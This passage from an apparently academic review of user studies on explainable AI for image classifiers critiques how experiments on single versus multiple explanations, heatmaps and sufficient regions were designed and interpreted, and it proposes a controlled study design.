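The graph made the questions particularly easy to answer. For example, one blurred copy might leave patches 3, 10 and 30 visible, and the other patches 24 and 31. If the graph gives a confidence of 75% for patches 3 and 10 and 45% for patch 24, the first copy is the obvious choice, since uncovering more patches usually doesn't lower the confidence. A participant can get this right by looking up two numbers, without any idea how the network recognizes the object. A participant shown only the three regions would have to guess how much confidence remains when a patch is missing, which could explain why scores fell without the smaller versions.

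The test was still meaningful, because objects are often partly hidden and someone who can predict how that affects a network's output knows something useful about the network. But the test didn't measure whether the graph would help people predict the label of a different photograph or decide whether a prediction is wrong.

The conclusions are also limited because all the participants were engineering students at one university, who may find graphs with confidence values easier to read than most people do. Miller warns that experts on decision-making models are not well placed to judge whether explanations are useful to laypeople. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* also says the task used images with multiple explanations. The graph adds less for the many images where the search finds only one.

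The study measured how well people predicted the network and how confident they were in their own answers. They were less confident when their answers were wrong. The study did not measure their confidence in the network's label or how much they valued the explanations. Chockler and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite it as showing that people value multiple explanations because these increase their confidence in the classification.

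The distinction matters because an explanation can increase people's trust in a network without improving their understanding of it. The same research group reports that in many of its user studies, simple heatmaps increased people's trust but did not improve their predictions of the network's output, and sometimes made them worse.

### Other experiments with users

Some of the graph's advantage over heatmaps may come from the kind of explanation rather than the number of explanations. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) compares two kinds in a study of 18 graduate students who knew machine learning but were not experts in explainable AI. The students saw an ImageNet image, the prediction of an image model, YOLOv8, and an explanation in terms of concepts. The explanation was either a sufficient condition, from a version of Anchors, or a set of importance scores. The students then predicted whether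 the model would give new images the same label.

The paper concludes that the sufficient conditions were more effective. It reaches the same conclusion for counterfactuals, which describe changes that would alter the label, in a task where participants predicted whether the label would change. The sample was small, and the explanations that did better came from the paper's own method. Still, the result fits the idea that readers can apply a sufficient condition to a new image more easily than a list of scores, even when they see only one explanation.

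Explanations may not help at all. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), participants did three tasks and had help from an AI only in the second. Their accuracy improved in that task, but the four groups that saw explanations did not differ noticeably from the two control groups. Seeing the AI's prediction alone helped just as much. In the third task, without the AI, participants did no better than in the first, so they had not learned anything lasting from the explanations. The experiment did not vary the number of explanations, but it shows why a study of several explanations also needs a group that sees only the prediction.

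The choice of task can also hide a benefit. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes two experiments in which people classified images themselves, helped by a tool that visualizes a few of the network's high-level features. The explanations did not help with four categories of breast cancer cells, because people learned to do the task almost as well as the network after brief practice. For seagull species that non-experts find hard to tell apart, the explanations raised accuracy from 56% to 72%. The paper suggests a better test of understanding, in which people predict the behaviour of several networks, some good and some bad. Someone who relied only on recognizing the object would then predict incorrectly whenever a network misclassified it.

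Two smaller results in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* also bear on how many explanations to show. In a study of 60 people, Nourani and colleagues (2019) found that meaningless explanations can make it harder to perceive how well an AI system performs. A selection that favours dissimilar regions may include a patch that looks meaningless. That patch could reveal a real fault or be an artefact of the mask that only confuses the user. In a second study, with 70 people, relevant information helped only after several interactions with the system. A single session of ten questions may therefore underestimate what people can learn from a complicated display.

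*DashAI*, a tool for building models without writing code, can present three kinds of explanation: how the prediction changes with a feature, how much the model depends on each feature, and SHAP scores for one case. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) compares showing these one after another with showing them all at once, using ten people per condition, half of them novices and half experts. The study aimed to assess usability and satisfaction, and participants in both conditions saw all three explanations. Its results can therefore inform how to display explanations, but can't show whether three explanations lead to better predictions than one.

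*Fool Me Once?* (2024) used a design that could separate such effects in a preregistered study of 85 clinical participants. An AI suggested a finding for each medical image, and the participants judged whether it was right. They received the suggestion with no explanation, a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. Comparing the last condition with each explanation alone can show whether adding a second explanation helps or harms. However, the study combined two different kinds of explanation, rather than two of the same kind, such as two sufficient regions.

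The same design would work for sufficient regions. Using the same interface, one group would see only the network's label, a second would see one region, a third would see two dissimilar regions, and a fourth would see two nearly identical ones. If two dissimilar regions improved participants' predictions more than two nearly identical ones did, the difference could not be due to the amount of material on screen. Asking participants which parts they think the network needs would also test the first step of the argument, that people mistake a sufficient region for a necessary one.
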